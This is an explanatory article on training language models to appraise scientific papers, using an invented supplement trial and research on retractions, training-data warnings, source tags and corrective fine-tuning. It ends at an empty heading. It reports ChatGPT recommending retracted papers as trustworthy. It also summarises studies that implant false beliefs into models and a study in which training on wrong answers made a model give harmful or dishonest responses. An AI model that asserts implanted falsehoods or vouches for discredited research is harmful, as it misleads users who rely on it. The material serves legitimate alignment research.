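# Training language models to appraise scientific papers critically

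## What critical appraisal asks of a language model

Critical appraisal means judging how far to trust a study's conclusion, based on its design, conduct, analysis and reporting. Doctors learn it to decide whether a published trial should change how they treat patients, and writers of systematic reviews, which summarize all the studies on one question, do it for every study they include. *Dissecting Through the Literature* (Almutairi, Alsarraf and colleagues, 2024) describes it as going through the main parts of a paper with a set of key questions, weighing the paper's strengths and weaknesses, and asking whether the result applies to the setting at hand. Reviewers often use a checklist, such as a risk-of-bias tool, to identify where a study's design or conduct could have skewed its result.

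Training a language model on scientific papers does not by itself teach it to appraise them. The model learns to produce text like its training data, and papers are full of confident conclusions. Absorption is when a model treats a paper's claims as true because it trained on the text. If a paper reports a trial that gives little reason to think a memory supplement works, a model that appraises the paper will say so, but a model that has absorbed it will answer that the supplement works. The same model may criticise the paper competently when a user pastes it in and asks for flaws, but repeat its claim when someone else asks what helps memory.

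### Where a model meets papers

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Developers collect a large body of text, including papers, abstracts, press releases and web pages about papers, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make it better at predicting the next fragment of text from what came before. The score depends only on whether the prediction matches the text as written. Suppose a paper ends with the sentence "the supplement improved memory more than placebo". The model scores well for predicting "placebo" after "more than", and it scores no worse if the numbers two pages earlier don't support the sentence. The same body of text also includes corrections, such as retraction notices and critical letters, but these are usually separate documents, and the model has to connect them to the paper through a shared title or an author's name.

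Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. To build an appraiser, developers might collect a few thousand papers, each with an expert's written critique, and train the model to produce the critique from the paper. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, a scorer grades it, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. This requires a way to tell good critiques from bad ones, but nobody has to write an ideal critique for the model to copy. A short program can check whether a critique correctly identifies an arithmetical error. A person or another model has to grade judgements, such as whether the comparison group was suitable, and the scorer's mistakes affect what the model learns.

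Retrieval gives a model new information without changing its weights. When a user asks a question, the system searches a library or the web and adds what it finds to the model's input. The model can therefore receive a retraction notice on the day a journal publishes it, even months after pretraining ended, but the search can also return the paper without the notice.

*When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026) gives two examples of ChatGPT selecting retracted papers when asked about trustworthy research. Asked whether any research into soy labels and taste could be trusted, ChatGPT named one paper, calling it peer-reviewed and "the most directly relevant", but did not mention that the journal had retracted it in April 2017. Asked for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a receptor on immune cells, regulates the immune response, it recommended a 2015 paper that the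 *Journal of Clinical Investigation* had retracted in July 2024 for falsified data. Two questions are too few to estimate an error rate, and the answers don't show whether ChatGPT knew the titles from training or found them through a search.

### A trial with three flaws

Consider an invented trial, with this abstract:

> We randomly assigned 40 adults to a memory supplement or a placebo, 20 to each group, and analysed all 40. At six weeks the supplement group had a mean score of 3.47 on a memory test marked in whole points. Memory improved significantly from baseline in the supplement group (p = 0.03) but not in the placebo group (p = 0.08). We conclude that the supplement improves memory more than placebo does.

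Before recruiting anyone, the researchers registered the trial publicly with the score at 12 weeks as the main outcome, but they don't mention week 12 anywhere in the paper.

A reader needs only arithmetic to see that a mean of 3.47 is impossible. Twenty whole-number scores add up to a whole number, so their mean must be a whole number divided by 20. A total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no total gives 3.47. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) turned this observation into a general check, called GRIM for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means. The reader multiplies the reported mean by the number of people (3.47 × 20 = 69.4), rounds to the nearest whole number (69), divides by the number of people again (3.45), and compares the result with the reported mean.

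According to Brown and Heathers, impossible means exist only when N × L is smaller than 10^D, where N is the number of people, L is the number of test items averaged for each person, and D is the number of decimal places in the mean. For a single item and two decimals, the check therefore works only for groups of fewer than 100 people. In such a group, roughly 100 − N of the 100 possible two-digit endings cannot occur. For a group of 20, that is 80 endings, so a random typing error has a four in five chance of producing an impossible mean, compared with one in four for a group of 75.

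Brown and Heathers tried the check on 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals. Of the 71 that reported data it could test, 36 had at least one apparently impossible mean, and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles, received nine sets, and found at least one genuine reporting error in each. The arithmetic is easy to automate, and the functions in scrutiny's *GRIM*, part of a package for the statistical language R, run it over a whole list of means.

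The check cannot identify the true mean or the cause of the error, which may be a typing mistake. It also depends on using the right sample size. If one of the 20 people in the supplement group had dropped out, a total of 66 points among the remaining 19 would give a mean that rounds to 3.47. A model that uses the 20 people recruited when the researchers analysed only 19 will report an error in a correct paper.

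Interpreting the p-values requires some knowledge of statistics. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and by convention a result is called significant when p is below 0.05. In the supplement trial, the researchers compared each group with its own starting point but never compared the groups with each other. People often do better the second time they take a memory test, even without a supplement, and two groups that improve by nearly the same amount can easily have p-values on opposite sides of 0.05.

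A reader can estimate the result of the missing comparison by assuming that individual gains vary equally in the two groups. With 20 people in each group, p-values of 0.03 and 0.08 correspond to t statistics (the average gain divided by its standard error) of about 2.35 and 1.85. The t statistic for the difference between the groups is then (2.35 − 1.85)/√2, or about 0.35, which gives a p-value of about 0.7 and so no evidence of a difference.

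Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, measured how often this practice misleads. They simulated trials with two groups of 30 and the same average improvement in both, so the treatments did not differ. In the trial they print in full, one group improved with P = 0.01 and the other with P = 0.08, close to the P values in the supplement trial. Of 10,000 simulated trials, 37.1% produced a significant change in one group but not in the other, whereas a valid test would mislead in 5%. If each group's test has a probability q of being significant, the probability that exactly one is significant is 2q(1 − q), which peaks at one half when q is 0.5.

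Their starting point was a real trial of an "anti-ageing" skin cream. The researchers reported P = 0.013 for the cream and P = 0.11 for the placebo, and took this as proof of clinical improvement. The media reported the improvement figures, 43% against 22%, but the researchers acknowledged only in their discussion that this difference was not significant. Both the cream trial and the supplement trial have a methodological mismatch, which is a gap between what a study's design, data or analysis can show and what the researchers conclude.

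However carefully a reader studies the paper, they can discover the change of outcome only by checking the registry entry. The change matters because researchers who measure memory twice and report the better result have two chances of a false positive. If the supplement has no effect, the probability of at least one significant result rises from 5% towards 9.75%, which it would reach if the two scores were independent. The change may have an innocent explanation, such as a funder who stopped paying before week 12, and a fair appraiser asks for one before suspecting anything worse.

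Even the link to the registry can be wrong. An October issue of Retraction Watch's newsletter, *Weekend reads* (2026), lists a heart-device paper that gave the registration number of the wrong trial.

Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, reported that the journal was investigating. A model given only the paper receives a well-formed number and no information about the investigation.

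Graders of a model's appraisal of the supplement trial have to count the flaws it misses separately from those it wrongly reports. Suppose the model reports the impossible mean, the missing comparison and the lack of a placebo group. It has found two of the three real flaws, so its recall is two thirds. The trial did have a placebo group, so one of the model's three reports is wrong and its precision is also two thirds. Graders also need to test the model on sound studies, whose methods can support their conclusions, because a model that marks every paper as flawed would never miss a bad one but would be useless. The false-alarm rate is the share of these sound studies that the model wrongly marks as flawed.

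### False, unsound, badly reported, retracted

The supplement trial gives no good reason to believe the supplement works, but it doesn't show that the supplement fails either. Anyone who builds training data has to distinguish between these two conclusions.

A sound method can still lead to a false conclusion. Bland and Altman also ran a correct analysis on their 10,000 simulated trials of treatments that did not differ, and found a significant difference in 458 of them (4.6%). An appraiser should pass those 458 trials, whose error only further trials could expose.

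A paper's argument can also be invalid even when its data support the conclusion. Bland and Altman describe a trial in which Kerrigan and colleagues gave surgical patients either simple or detailed information about their operation. Anxiety fell significantly with simple information (P = 0.01) but not with detailed information (P = 0.2), and Kerrigan and colleagues concluded from this that the two differed, the same mistake as in the supplement trial. A direct comparison, adjusted for initial anxiety, then showed significantly higher anxiety in the detailed-information group, so the data did support their conclusion.

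Bad reporting can hide good methods. The Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, a network that runs cancer trials, adequately concealed the allocation in each of 56 trials, meaning that the staff enrolling patients could not foresee which treatment came next, but only 42% of the papers reported this. A reporting guideline such as CONSORT, which covers randomised trials, lists what a paper must include, but authors can follow it fully and still describe a badly flawed design.

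Human appraisals often blur this distinction. *Student Paramedic and Practice Educator Experiences of Ambulance Placements* reviews seven studies, and nearly all the criticisms it lists are that something was unclear: recruitment in two studies, the rigour of the analysis in three, and validity in one. A model trained on verdicts like these may learn to detect missing information but still miss errors in the research.

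Retraction is a journal's formal notice that readers should no longer rely on a published paper, and the reasons for it vary. A publisher that prints an article twice by mistake may retract one copy, even though nothing is wrong with the science or the reporting. Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Linking citation and retraction data reveals the demographics of scientific retractions*, excluded retractions that were clearly not due to any author error, and warn that those remaining do not always signify misconduct. In September 2026 Retraction Watch reported that the journal *PeerJ* had retracted a study that secretly observed tourists' reactions to snakes. Observing people secretly raises a question about consent, but a study can fail on consent and still report accurate observations. Other retractions do concern the method, such as that of a *Nature* paper on "atmospheric thirst",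 which its Oxford authors withdrew for calculation errors (Retraction Watch, 2026). Retractions are therefore a rough training label for unsoundness. The supplement trial could also stay in a journal for decades without being retracted.

### Retracted papers and the papers that cite them

The Retraction Watch Database held more than 18,000 papers and conference materials when it opened in October 2018, according to Taylor, in *Retraction Watch Launches Its Database of Papers*. Retraction Watch reported that it held more than 59,000 retractions by May 2025 (*Weekend reads*, 2025) and over 67,000 in September 2026.

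The growth has not been smooth. TUHH (2026), the technical university in Hamburg, reports a record of more than 10,000 retractions in 2023. In testimony to a US congressional subcommittee in April 2026, Retraction Watch traced the spike to the publisher Wiley, which retracted 11,000 papers after buying Hindawi, another publisher. The peak therefore reflects one large clean-up more than the quality of research in 2023. Retraction Watch also called the growing retraction rate a sign of progress, but complained that retractions still take too long and happen too seldom.

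These numbers are tiny compared with the whole literature. *Retraction data are still useless* (2026), a post by a researcher at the University of Regensburg, puts retractions at 0.02–0.04% of all articles, and at around 0.2% a year at today's rates. It contrasts this with estimates that 40% to over 80% of the remaining literature is unreliable. That range is wide enough to make planning hard, and it depends on what counts as unreliable. But even a tenth of the lower figure, 4%, would be twenty times the current yearly rate of retraction.

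Retracted claims also appear in the papers that cite them, so a model can learn a claim without being trained on the original paper. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, runs Feet of Clay, a detector that looks for such papers. By February 2026 it had found 1.12 million of them, citing about 12,000 retracted studies, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Retract papers based on flawed citations,’ urges integrity tsar* (2026). The count somewhat overstates the damage, because a paper may have cited a study before its retraction or only in passing. In an extreme case, a book chapter on lung cancer cited 64 studies that were retracted or under an expression of concern (a journal's public warning about a paper). Its editors retracted the chapter two months after publication.

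Retracted papers continue to be cited. For the soy-label paper that ChatGPT recommended, McIntosh and Agrawal found that 19 of 94 citations came after the retraction, and for the TIGIT paper 60 of 529, in little more than two years. Retraction Watch reported in 2026 that just over 400 US patents cite retracted papers. A training corpus that included everything written about the TIGIT paper would contain one retraction notice and 529 citations.

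## Deciding what to do with flawed papers before training: remove, label or tag them

A developer who knows that a paper is flawed can remove it from the training data, add a warning to its text, or attach a source tag, a marker of the text's origin or reliability. Removal deals only with flaws that someone has already found. In most experiments, models still learned claims that came with warnings. Tags have worked somewhat better, but mostly in experiments with invented facts and small models.

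### What the training objective rewards

Pretraining makes one number, the loss, as small as possible. For a text made of tokens (words or fragments of words) x₁, x₂, and so on, the loss is

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, given all the text before it. A token with p = 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with p = 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with p = 0.01 adds 4.6. If training on the supplement trial raises the probability of "placebo" after "more than" from 0.5 to 0.9, that token's share of the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.11, whatever the trial's data show.

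The training loss is summed over the whole corpus, so repeating a claim raises the probability the model gives it. Suppose ten web pages contain the question "Does the supplement improve memory?", and nine continue with "Yes" and one with "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of q and "No" a probability of 1 − q, the ten pages add −9 log q − log(1 − q) to the loss. This amount is smallest at q = 0.9. Training therefore pushes q towards the proportion of pages that make the claim, regardless of the quality of their evidence.

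But each probability depends on the preceding text. If the page with "No" opens with a retraction notice, the model can lower the loss further by predicting "Yes" on ordinary pages and "No" after a notice. A model trained on this objective could therefore learn to recite a flawed paper without treating its claim as true elsewhere, but it may not. The formula doesn't determine which answer the model will give to a user's question, which usually comes without a notice, so this has to be tested experimentally.

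### Removing the papers

Developers get many papers in bulk from publishers. In July 2024 Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a $10 million agreement that gave Microsoft access to nearly 3,000 academic journals for AI training. Wiley and other publishers have made similar deals. A journal that retracts a paper normally keeps it in the archive and attaches a notice, so a buyer of the whole archive also gets the retracted papers unless someone filters them out. Neither Informa nor Microsoft publicly described such a filter. Publishers have little reason to build one, since it costs money, needs rerunning after every new retraction, and leaves them with less text to sell.

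Papers may also reach training data through pirate libraries. The Atlantic's *The Unbelievable Scale of AI's Pirated-Books Problem* (2025) covers Library Genesis, which Meta and OpenAI are accused of using to train their models. A pirated copy has no dependable link to the publisher's later notices.

Removal is simple. A developer matches each paper's DOI, its permanent identifier, against a retraction database and drops the matches. This removes well under one article in a thousand, a negligible loss of training data, and the model can't learn from the text of the removed papers.

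Filtering out retracted papers still leaves many flawed ones in the training data. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) analysed 46,087 retractions and found rates from 3.97 per 10,000 publications at Elsevier to 320.02 at Hindawi. A filter would remove about one Hindawi paper in 31 but only one Elsevier paper in 2,500. Paper quality probably explains some of that eightyfold gap. But much of Hindawi's figure comes from Wiley's clean-up after it bought Hindawi, and a publisher that investigates less leaves more bad papers unretracted. A developer could also filter by journal. The analyst Christos Petrou found that 34 journals with more than 20 retractions each accounted for 51% of all retractions in 2022. Dropping those journals entirely would remove bad papers that nobody has retracted yet, but also some sound ones.

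Even with a perfect list of retractions, papers that cite the retracted work would stay in the corpus. Hsiao and Schneider examined 13,252 passages that cited retracted biomedical papers after the retraction, and only 5.4% acknowledged it. The list also goes out of date as soon as training starts. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) examines the separate question of how much finished models know about retractions.

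A model needs flawed papers to learn how to appraise research. Developers can leave retracted papers out of pretraining, then use them in fine-tuning, each paired with a critique that explains the flaw.

### Writing a warning into the text

The alternative is to keep the paper and add a line at the top, such as "This paper has been retracted and its data do not support its conclusion." The model might then learn the paper's claim only as something that appears under a warning.

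Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested warnings of this kind as part of a larger study of how to implant false facts in language models. Safety researchers implant false facts to see how a model behaves when it holds them. The most effective method, synthetic-document fine-tuning, starts from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false fact is true. A language model lists the kinds of document that world would contain, including academic papers, news articles and textbooks, then proposes specific documents, writes them and revises them. For each fact, Slocum and colleagues mixed 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict the text, as in pretraining.

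They did this for 24 false facts of varying plausibility. Some were blatantly false, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Others were plausible news or technical claims, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. One is close to the problem of flawed trials. In it, Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and a unanimous path to approval. The approval was actually controversial and ended in a recall.

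Slocum and colleagues measured belief by how far the model treated an implanted fact like one it had learned in the ordinary way. They first gave it tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it. For example, a model trained to take 450°F as the normal temperature for baking a cake (the usual figure is 350°F) had to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They then challenged the belief by telling the model that its recent training was false and that it should reason from first principles, asking it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and having a second model argue against the false fact for four turns. A separate model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether the answers were consistent with the false fact or the true one. Finally, they used linear probes, simple classifiers that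 read a model's internal activity, to check whether the model represented the false statement in the same way as true ones.

Most implanted facts persisted, except the blatantly false ones. When asked to criticise a text built on the false fact, the models typically failed to find the falsehood. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before answering, which changed its position in at most 10% of its reasoning traces. A stricter kind of probe could still distinguish most implanted facts from genuine ones, but it missed the most plausible. Absorption is hard to detect when a model's behaviour differs between tasks, as it did in the model implanted with an inverse cube law of gravity. That model used the law to solve physics problems, yet correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

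Slocum and colleagues then put warnings at the top of every training document. A general warning said the document was synthetic and had been inserted into models' training data "to make them believe something false". A longer version also listed the false parts. Both weakened belief in the blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. A more conspicuous warning, which called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", did no better.

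The models could understand the warnings, since they easily picked out the disclaimer when asked whether the documents were trustworthy. Slocum and colleagues can only guess at what goes wrong in training. The models may not use this ability there, or they may recognise the falsehood and learn the claim anyway. One possible reason is that a model that learns the claim in general has about the same loss on the 40,000 documents as one that learns it only under a warning, and the web pages in the mix rarely contradict a plausible claim. A blatant falsehood, by contrast, conflicts with much of what the model has already learned. If this is right, labelling is less likely to work for flawed papers, because their conclusions are usually plausible.

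Later work supports this. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning models on documents that flag a claim as false makes them believe the claim. One of the false claims was that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. According to Ars Technica's report, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the belief persisted when the documents repeated the denial many times, and when they appeared to come from an unreliable source such as a debunked conspiracy website. Corrections that gave the true fact, such as that Noah Lyles won the race, helped more, but still left an average belief rate of 39.9% across six claims.

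A reader in the online discussion of *Negation Neglect* asked whether the effect occurs outside such experiments, such as with a novel in which Sheeran wins a medal. The objection is fair, because models train on a great deal of fiction and don't usually repeat its plots as news. Ordinary text presumably contains cues that a bare warning lacks. Informal fine-tuning experiments by gabeorosan, a user of the forum LessWrong, support this. Models mostly ignored a plain statement that a document was false, but believed its claims significantly less when the text came from a known fiction author or when a credible expert called it false. If that result holds up, a retraction notice in a journal's usual wording, or a critical letter from a named statistician, may be a better label than a sentence the developer invents.

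Slocum and colleagues also rewrote their documents to find out what makes a model believe a claim. Documents that agreed with one another and stated the fact directly worked much better than vague or inconsistent ones. Attributing the claim to famous people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. If the same is true of scientific papers, a model will come to believe a claim from an obscure journal as easily as one from a famous university, provided that enough other texts agree with it.

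Greater variety among the documents also made the models apply the false fact much more widely, though it hardly affected their answers to direct questions. A retracted claim gets similarly varied and consistent support from citing papers, press releases and patents. The models typically came to believe the false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so a model may learn little from a single paper, and removing that paper may achieve little if everything that repeats it remains. These figures come from fine-tuning, and pretraining may need more or fewer documents.

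Slocum and colleagues did find one instruction that kept a model from believing the false claims it was trained on. They trained the model on conversations instead of documents, and opened each conversation by stating that a set of claims was false and telling the model to pretend they were true. When they left this instruction out at test time, the model answered as if it had never learned the claims. The instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents, where it stopped belief completely only for blatant falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it normally answers. A developer could turn retracted papers into such conversations, but would first have to identify every false claim in them.

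### Tagging the source

A tag does not have to mean anything before training. Training can give it a meaning by pairing it with text that the rest of the corpus supports or contradicts.

This idea comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages. In the first stage, the model saw definitions of the strings and, as separate texts, questions and answers about them. Each definition carried one of two tags, also random strings, one for reliable definitions and the other for unreliable ones. The answers always matched the reliable definitions and never matched the unreliable ones. For example, if a reliable definition said that "xyz" was Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as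 a queen. In the second stage, the model saw only definitions of new strings, with the same two tags. When then asked about the new strings, it gave more correct answers for those with the reliable tag.

Since the tags had no meaning beforehand, the first stage must have changed how much the model learned from each kind of text in the second. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training affected how the model learned later. They found a clue to the mechanism in the gradients, the directions in which training texts push the weights. After the first stage, a definition with the reliable tag pushed the weights in a direction closer to that of its matching questions and answers. They don't know exactly what causes this.

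The effect was small, but it held up over 20 repetitions and was stronger in larger models. Oddly, when asked directly which name a string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a brand-new tag than on those with the reliable one. So it may have learned to discount the unreliable tag, which is what a developer wants for flawed papers, more than to favour the reliable one.

A tag affected the model only to the extent that the other texts agreed with it. When the tag correctly predicted whether a definition was right 50% of the time, the model treated the tags alike. At 95%, the model relied on the tag even more than on whether the individual definition fitted the answers. This could undermine a "retracted" tag. If most citing papers repeat a retracted claim without comment, the rest of the corpus will agree with the tagged text, and the model won't learn to discount it. Tagging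 would probably work best in a corpus that also contains criticisms, failed replications and better trials.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tagged real web pages at pretraining scale. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without addresses. Only the document's own tokens counted towards the loss. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, the same as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. The addresses could also steer the finished model, which scored 60.9% on a test of common-sense questions when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with that of the message board 4chan.

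Benchmark scores don't measure whether the model gave more credence to Wikipedia's claims than to 4chan's. Gao and colleagues concluded from tests with scrambled web addresses that the tags mainly group documents by source. A journal's web address would group its papers without extra work, but the sound and flawed papers in that journal would then share a tag. If retracted papers appear in the untagged final stage of training, nothing in the text will distinguish them from sound ones, so leaving them out of that stage seems safer.

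In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any fact a researcher placed in a tag. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on synthetic documents about up to 10,000 facts, with each document preceded by a tag stating its fact. On simple questions about facts that had not appeared in training, the share of answers that acted on the tagged fact without mentioning the tag rose from 9% in the original model to 86% in the fine-tuned one.

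The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, matters more for flawed papers. Sutradhar and Roger compared rates of 6 × 10⁻⁵, 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. With the tag in the prompt, all three soon produced the same level of belief in the false fact. Without the tag, belief stayed at the original model's level only at 6 × 10⁻⁵, and at both higher rates the model believed the false fact. A tag can therefore limit belief in a claim to contexts that contain the tag, which the warnings of Slocum and colleagues failed to do for plausible claims. But doubling the learning rate was enough to make the model believe the claim without the tag, and the safe rate may be quite different for another model or training method.

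The tag in this experiment also stated the fact itself, whereas a tag for a paper would give only a status such as "retracted" or "high risk of bias". The main training mix included ordinary untagged instructions, paired with the original model's own answers. A developer who tags papers could similarly add untagged questions about the same topics, with answers based on sound studies.

None of these experiments used real flawed papers. The false claims came from invented documents or random strings, and Gao and colleagues used web pages without marking any of them as unsound. The results may not carry over to real papers, because a real paper contains methods and numbers that may let a model work out the flaw, and other papers may contradict it. To test this directly at small scale, a developer could continue training two copies of an open model on the same few thousand papers, tag the retracted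 ones for one copy only, and ask both copies about the retracted papers' claims without mentioning the papers.

### Correcting the model afterwards

If a model has already been trained on a flawed claim, the developer can train it on the truth. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested how far this repairs the damage. They trained models on false capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and then had them play a game in which a fixed program tries to pick a country's capital from eight cities. The program uses only the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities. It can still pick correctly if one answer is wrong. Because the program never changes, its pick can change only if the model's answers do.

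After corrective training, the model preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons, so it would have passed a simple factual check. But in the game, the program found the right card 10.8% of the time, slightly less than the 12.5% expected from guessing, and most of its wrong picks were not the false capital. The model's yes-or-no answers had become almost random, as it answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct. The program found the right card 88.4% of the time with a matched model that went through the same correction but had never seen the false statements.

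This result comes from one model and three runs, in which false statements had replaced the true ones. The problem was much smaller when Tian and Rizoiu added false statements beside the true ones, with accuracy in the game at 88.8% before correction and 82.7% after it. A well-studied medical question probably resembles this milder case, since the corpus contains other trials. A claim that only one team has published looks more like replacement. The falsehood also can't be relied on to fade, since in a related run 2,048 further training updates without the false statements increased the false answers from 121 to 146 out of 165.

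Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. Facebook posts during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires claimed more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. After models were trained on the posts, 15 of their 36 answers about the fires included a claim of arson arrests, though only seven of those 15 gave the figure 183. Such a claim appeared in 3 of 36 answers from models trained on corrected versions of the posts, and in 1 of 36 from models trained on neutral text. Rewriting a claim before training may therefore work better than adding a warning to it, although the experiments are too different to compare closely.

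The wording mattered more than the number. When passages gave the correct count of 24 but said it was the number of arrests for arson, 58.3% of responses repeated the false story. Replacing 3.47 in the supplement trial with a possible mean, but leaving "improves memory" in the text, would probably have a similar result.

Corrective training can also have side effects when the model doesn't accept the correction. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (*Knowingly Wrong*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then tested it on unrelated questions. The more strongly the model had disbelieved the training answers, the more often it gave misaligned (harmful or dishonest) responses. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned responses rose from 4% with mildly wrong answers to over 60% with the most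 absurd ones.

Researchers taught a model false versions of 12 recent facts in two ways. One dataset trained the model simply to assert the false outcome. The other described a world in which that outcome had happened, including its consequences. For 11 of the 12 facts, the bare assertions caused more misalignment than the descriptions. Among models trained on bare assertions, those that still represented the true fact more strongly tended to be more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another.

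This casts some doubt on telling a model to pretend, because that training also makes it assert things it believes are false. It may matter, though, that Slocum and colleagues kept the instruction in the training conversations, whereas Villegas-Suarez and colleagues removed theirs before training.

The finding may also apply to true corrections. If a model has learned the supplement claim as true, a few thousand examples that flatly deny it would contradict what the model learned, much as the false facts did. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested this conflict only with falsehoods, so the risk for corrections is an extrapolation. Still, it is a reason to train on corrections that explain why the claim is wrong, citing the impossible mean and the missing comparison between the groups, instead of bare denials. Screening the data beforehand would probably not reveal the problem, because a safety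 classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, including those that misaligned the model most.

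## Turning an appraisal checklist into steps a model can follow

To explain why a claim is wrong, a model first has to find the flaw. Human reviewers usually look for flaws with a checklist. Developers can give a model the checklist's questions one at a time and write a program that combines its answers by fixed rules, so that people can check every step. The verdicts are not yet reliable. In studies published up to November 2026, models often disagreed with human reviewers about a trial's risk of bias, but the reviewers often disagreed with each other too.

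### Four instruments

RoB 2 is Cochrane's current tool for assessing the risk of bias in randomised trials. Cochrane is an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments. Reviewers apply the tool to one result of a trial at a time, and each result takes about half an hour.

The Critical Appraisal Skills Programme (CASP) publishes broader and simpler checklists, one for each common study design. A reader uses the checklist for trials to judge whether the result is valid, how large it is and whether it applies to local patients.

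CONSORT, the reporting guideline for trials, has 25 items in its 2010 version and covers only what a paper reports. Suppose the supplement researchers had written that people who arrived on Mondays got the supplement and people who arrived on Tuesdays got the placebo. That sentence would satisfy the CONSORT item on how they generated the allocation sequence, but the trial would fail the first question of RoB 2 because the sequence was not random.

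GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of all the evidence on a question, from high to very low. Randomised trials start at high, and reviewers lower the rating for problems such as inconsistent results, small samples or signs that negative studies went unpublished. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* (Lai, Lin and Liu, 2026) points out that risk of bias is another reason to lower it, so reviewers can use RoB 2 judgements in a GRADE rating. A user who asks whether a supplement improves memory wants something like a GRADE rating, which a model can't work out from one paper.

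### RoB 2 applied to the supplement trial

The assessor first names the result to judge, here the memory score at six weeks. The assessor then answers up to 22 signalling questions in five domains, which are specific questions about the trial's methods, such as "Was the allocation sequence random?" *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) prints the full list. The possible answers are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information". Some questions apply only after certain answers. For example, if the researchers have data for nearly everyone, the assessor skips the three questions about how missing data might have distorted the result. For the supplement trial, the assessor needs to answer 13 of the 22.

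A flowchart for each domain turns the answers into a proposed judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The overall judgement is normally the worst of the five domain judgements, though it can also be high risk if several domains are rated "some concerns".

| Domain | Answers for the supplement trial | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Randomisation | The paper says "randomly assigned" and gives no details: no information | Some concerns |
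| 2. Deviations from the intended treatment | With a placebo, participants and staff probably didn't know who got what; the researchers analysed all 40 people | Low |
| 3. Missing outcome data | None missing | Low |
| 4. Measurement of the outcome | Both groups took the same test, and the scorers probably didn't know the groups | Low |
| 5. Selection of the reported result | The registry entry names week 12 and the paper reports week 6: probably selected | High |
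| Overall | The worst domain decides | High |

The high rating depends on the registry entry. In question 5.2, the assessor judges whether the researchers probably chose the result from several eligible measurements, including those at different time points, because of what it showed. An assessor who reads only the paper can't know about week 12 and would answer "no information", which leads to a rating of "some concerns". A charitable assessor who has seen the registry entry but wants to hear the researchers' explanation first would give the same answer.

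Neither the impossible mean nor the missing comparison between the groups affects this verdict. None of the 22 questions involves checking the arithmetic. Question 2.6 comes closest to covering the missing comparison, since it is about whether the researchers used "an appropriate analysis" to estimate the effect of assignment to the treatment. But its follow-up question shows that it is about analyzing people in the groups they were randomly assigned to, which the supplement researchers did.

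The gap exists because RoB 2 is meant for judging a numerical result, usually a difference between groups. A systematic reviewer would calculate that difference from the data and ignore the researchers' conclusion, but a model that answers questions about memory supplements has to deal with the conclusion.

If the researchers had registered week 6 and their planned analysis, and had added a sentence about a computer-generated list held by an independent pharmacy, every domain would be rated low risk, even though the abstract would still contain the impossible mean and the unsupported conclusion. A developer who starts from RoB 2 should therefore add at least a program that runs the GRIM check on every reported mean and a question about whether the researchers tested the difference they claim.

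### From checklist to procedure

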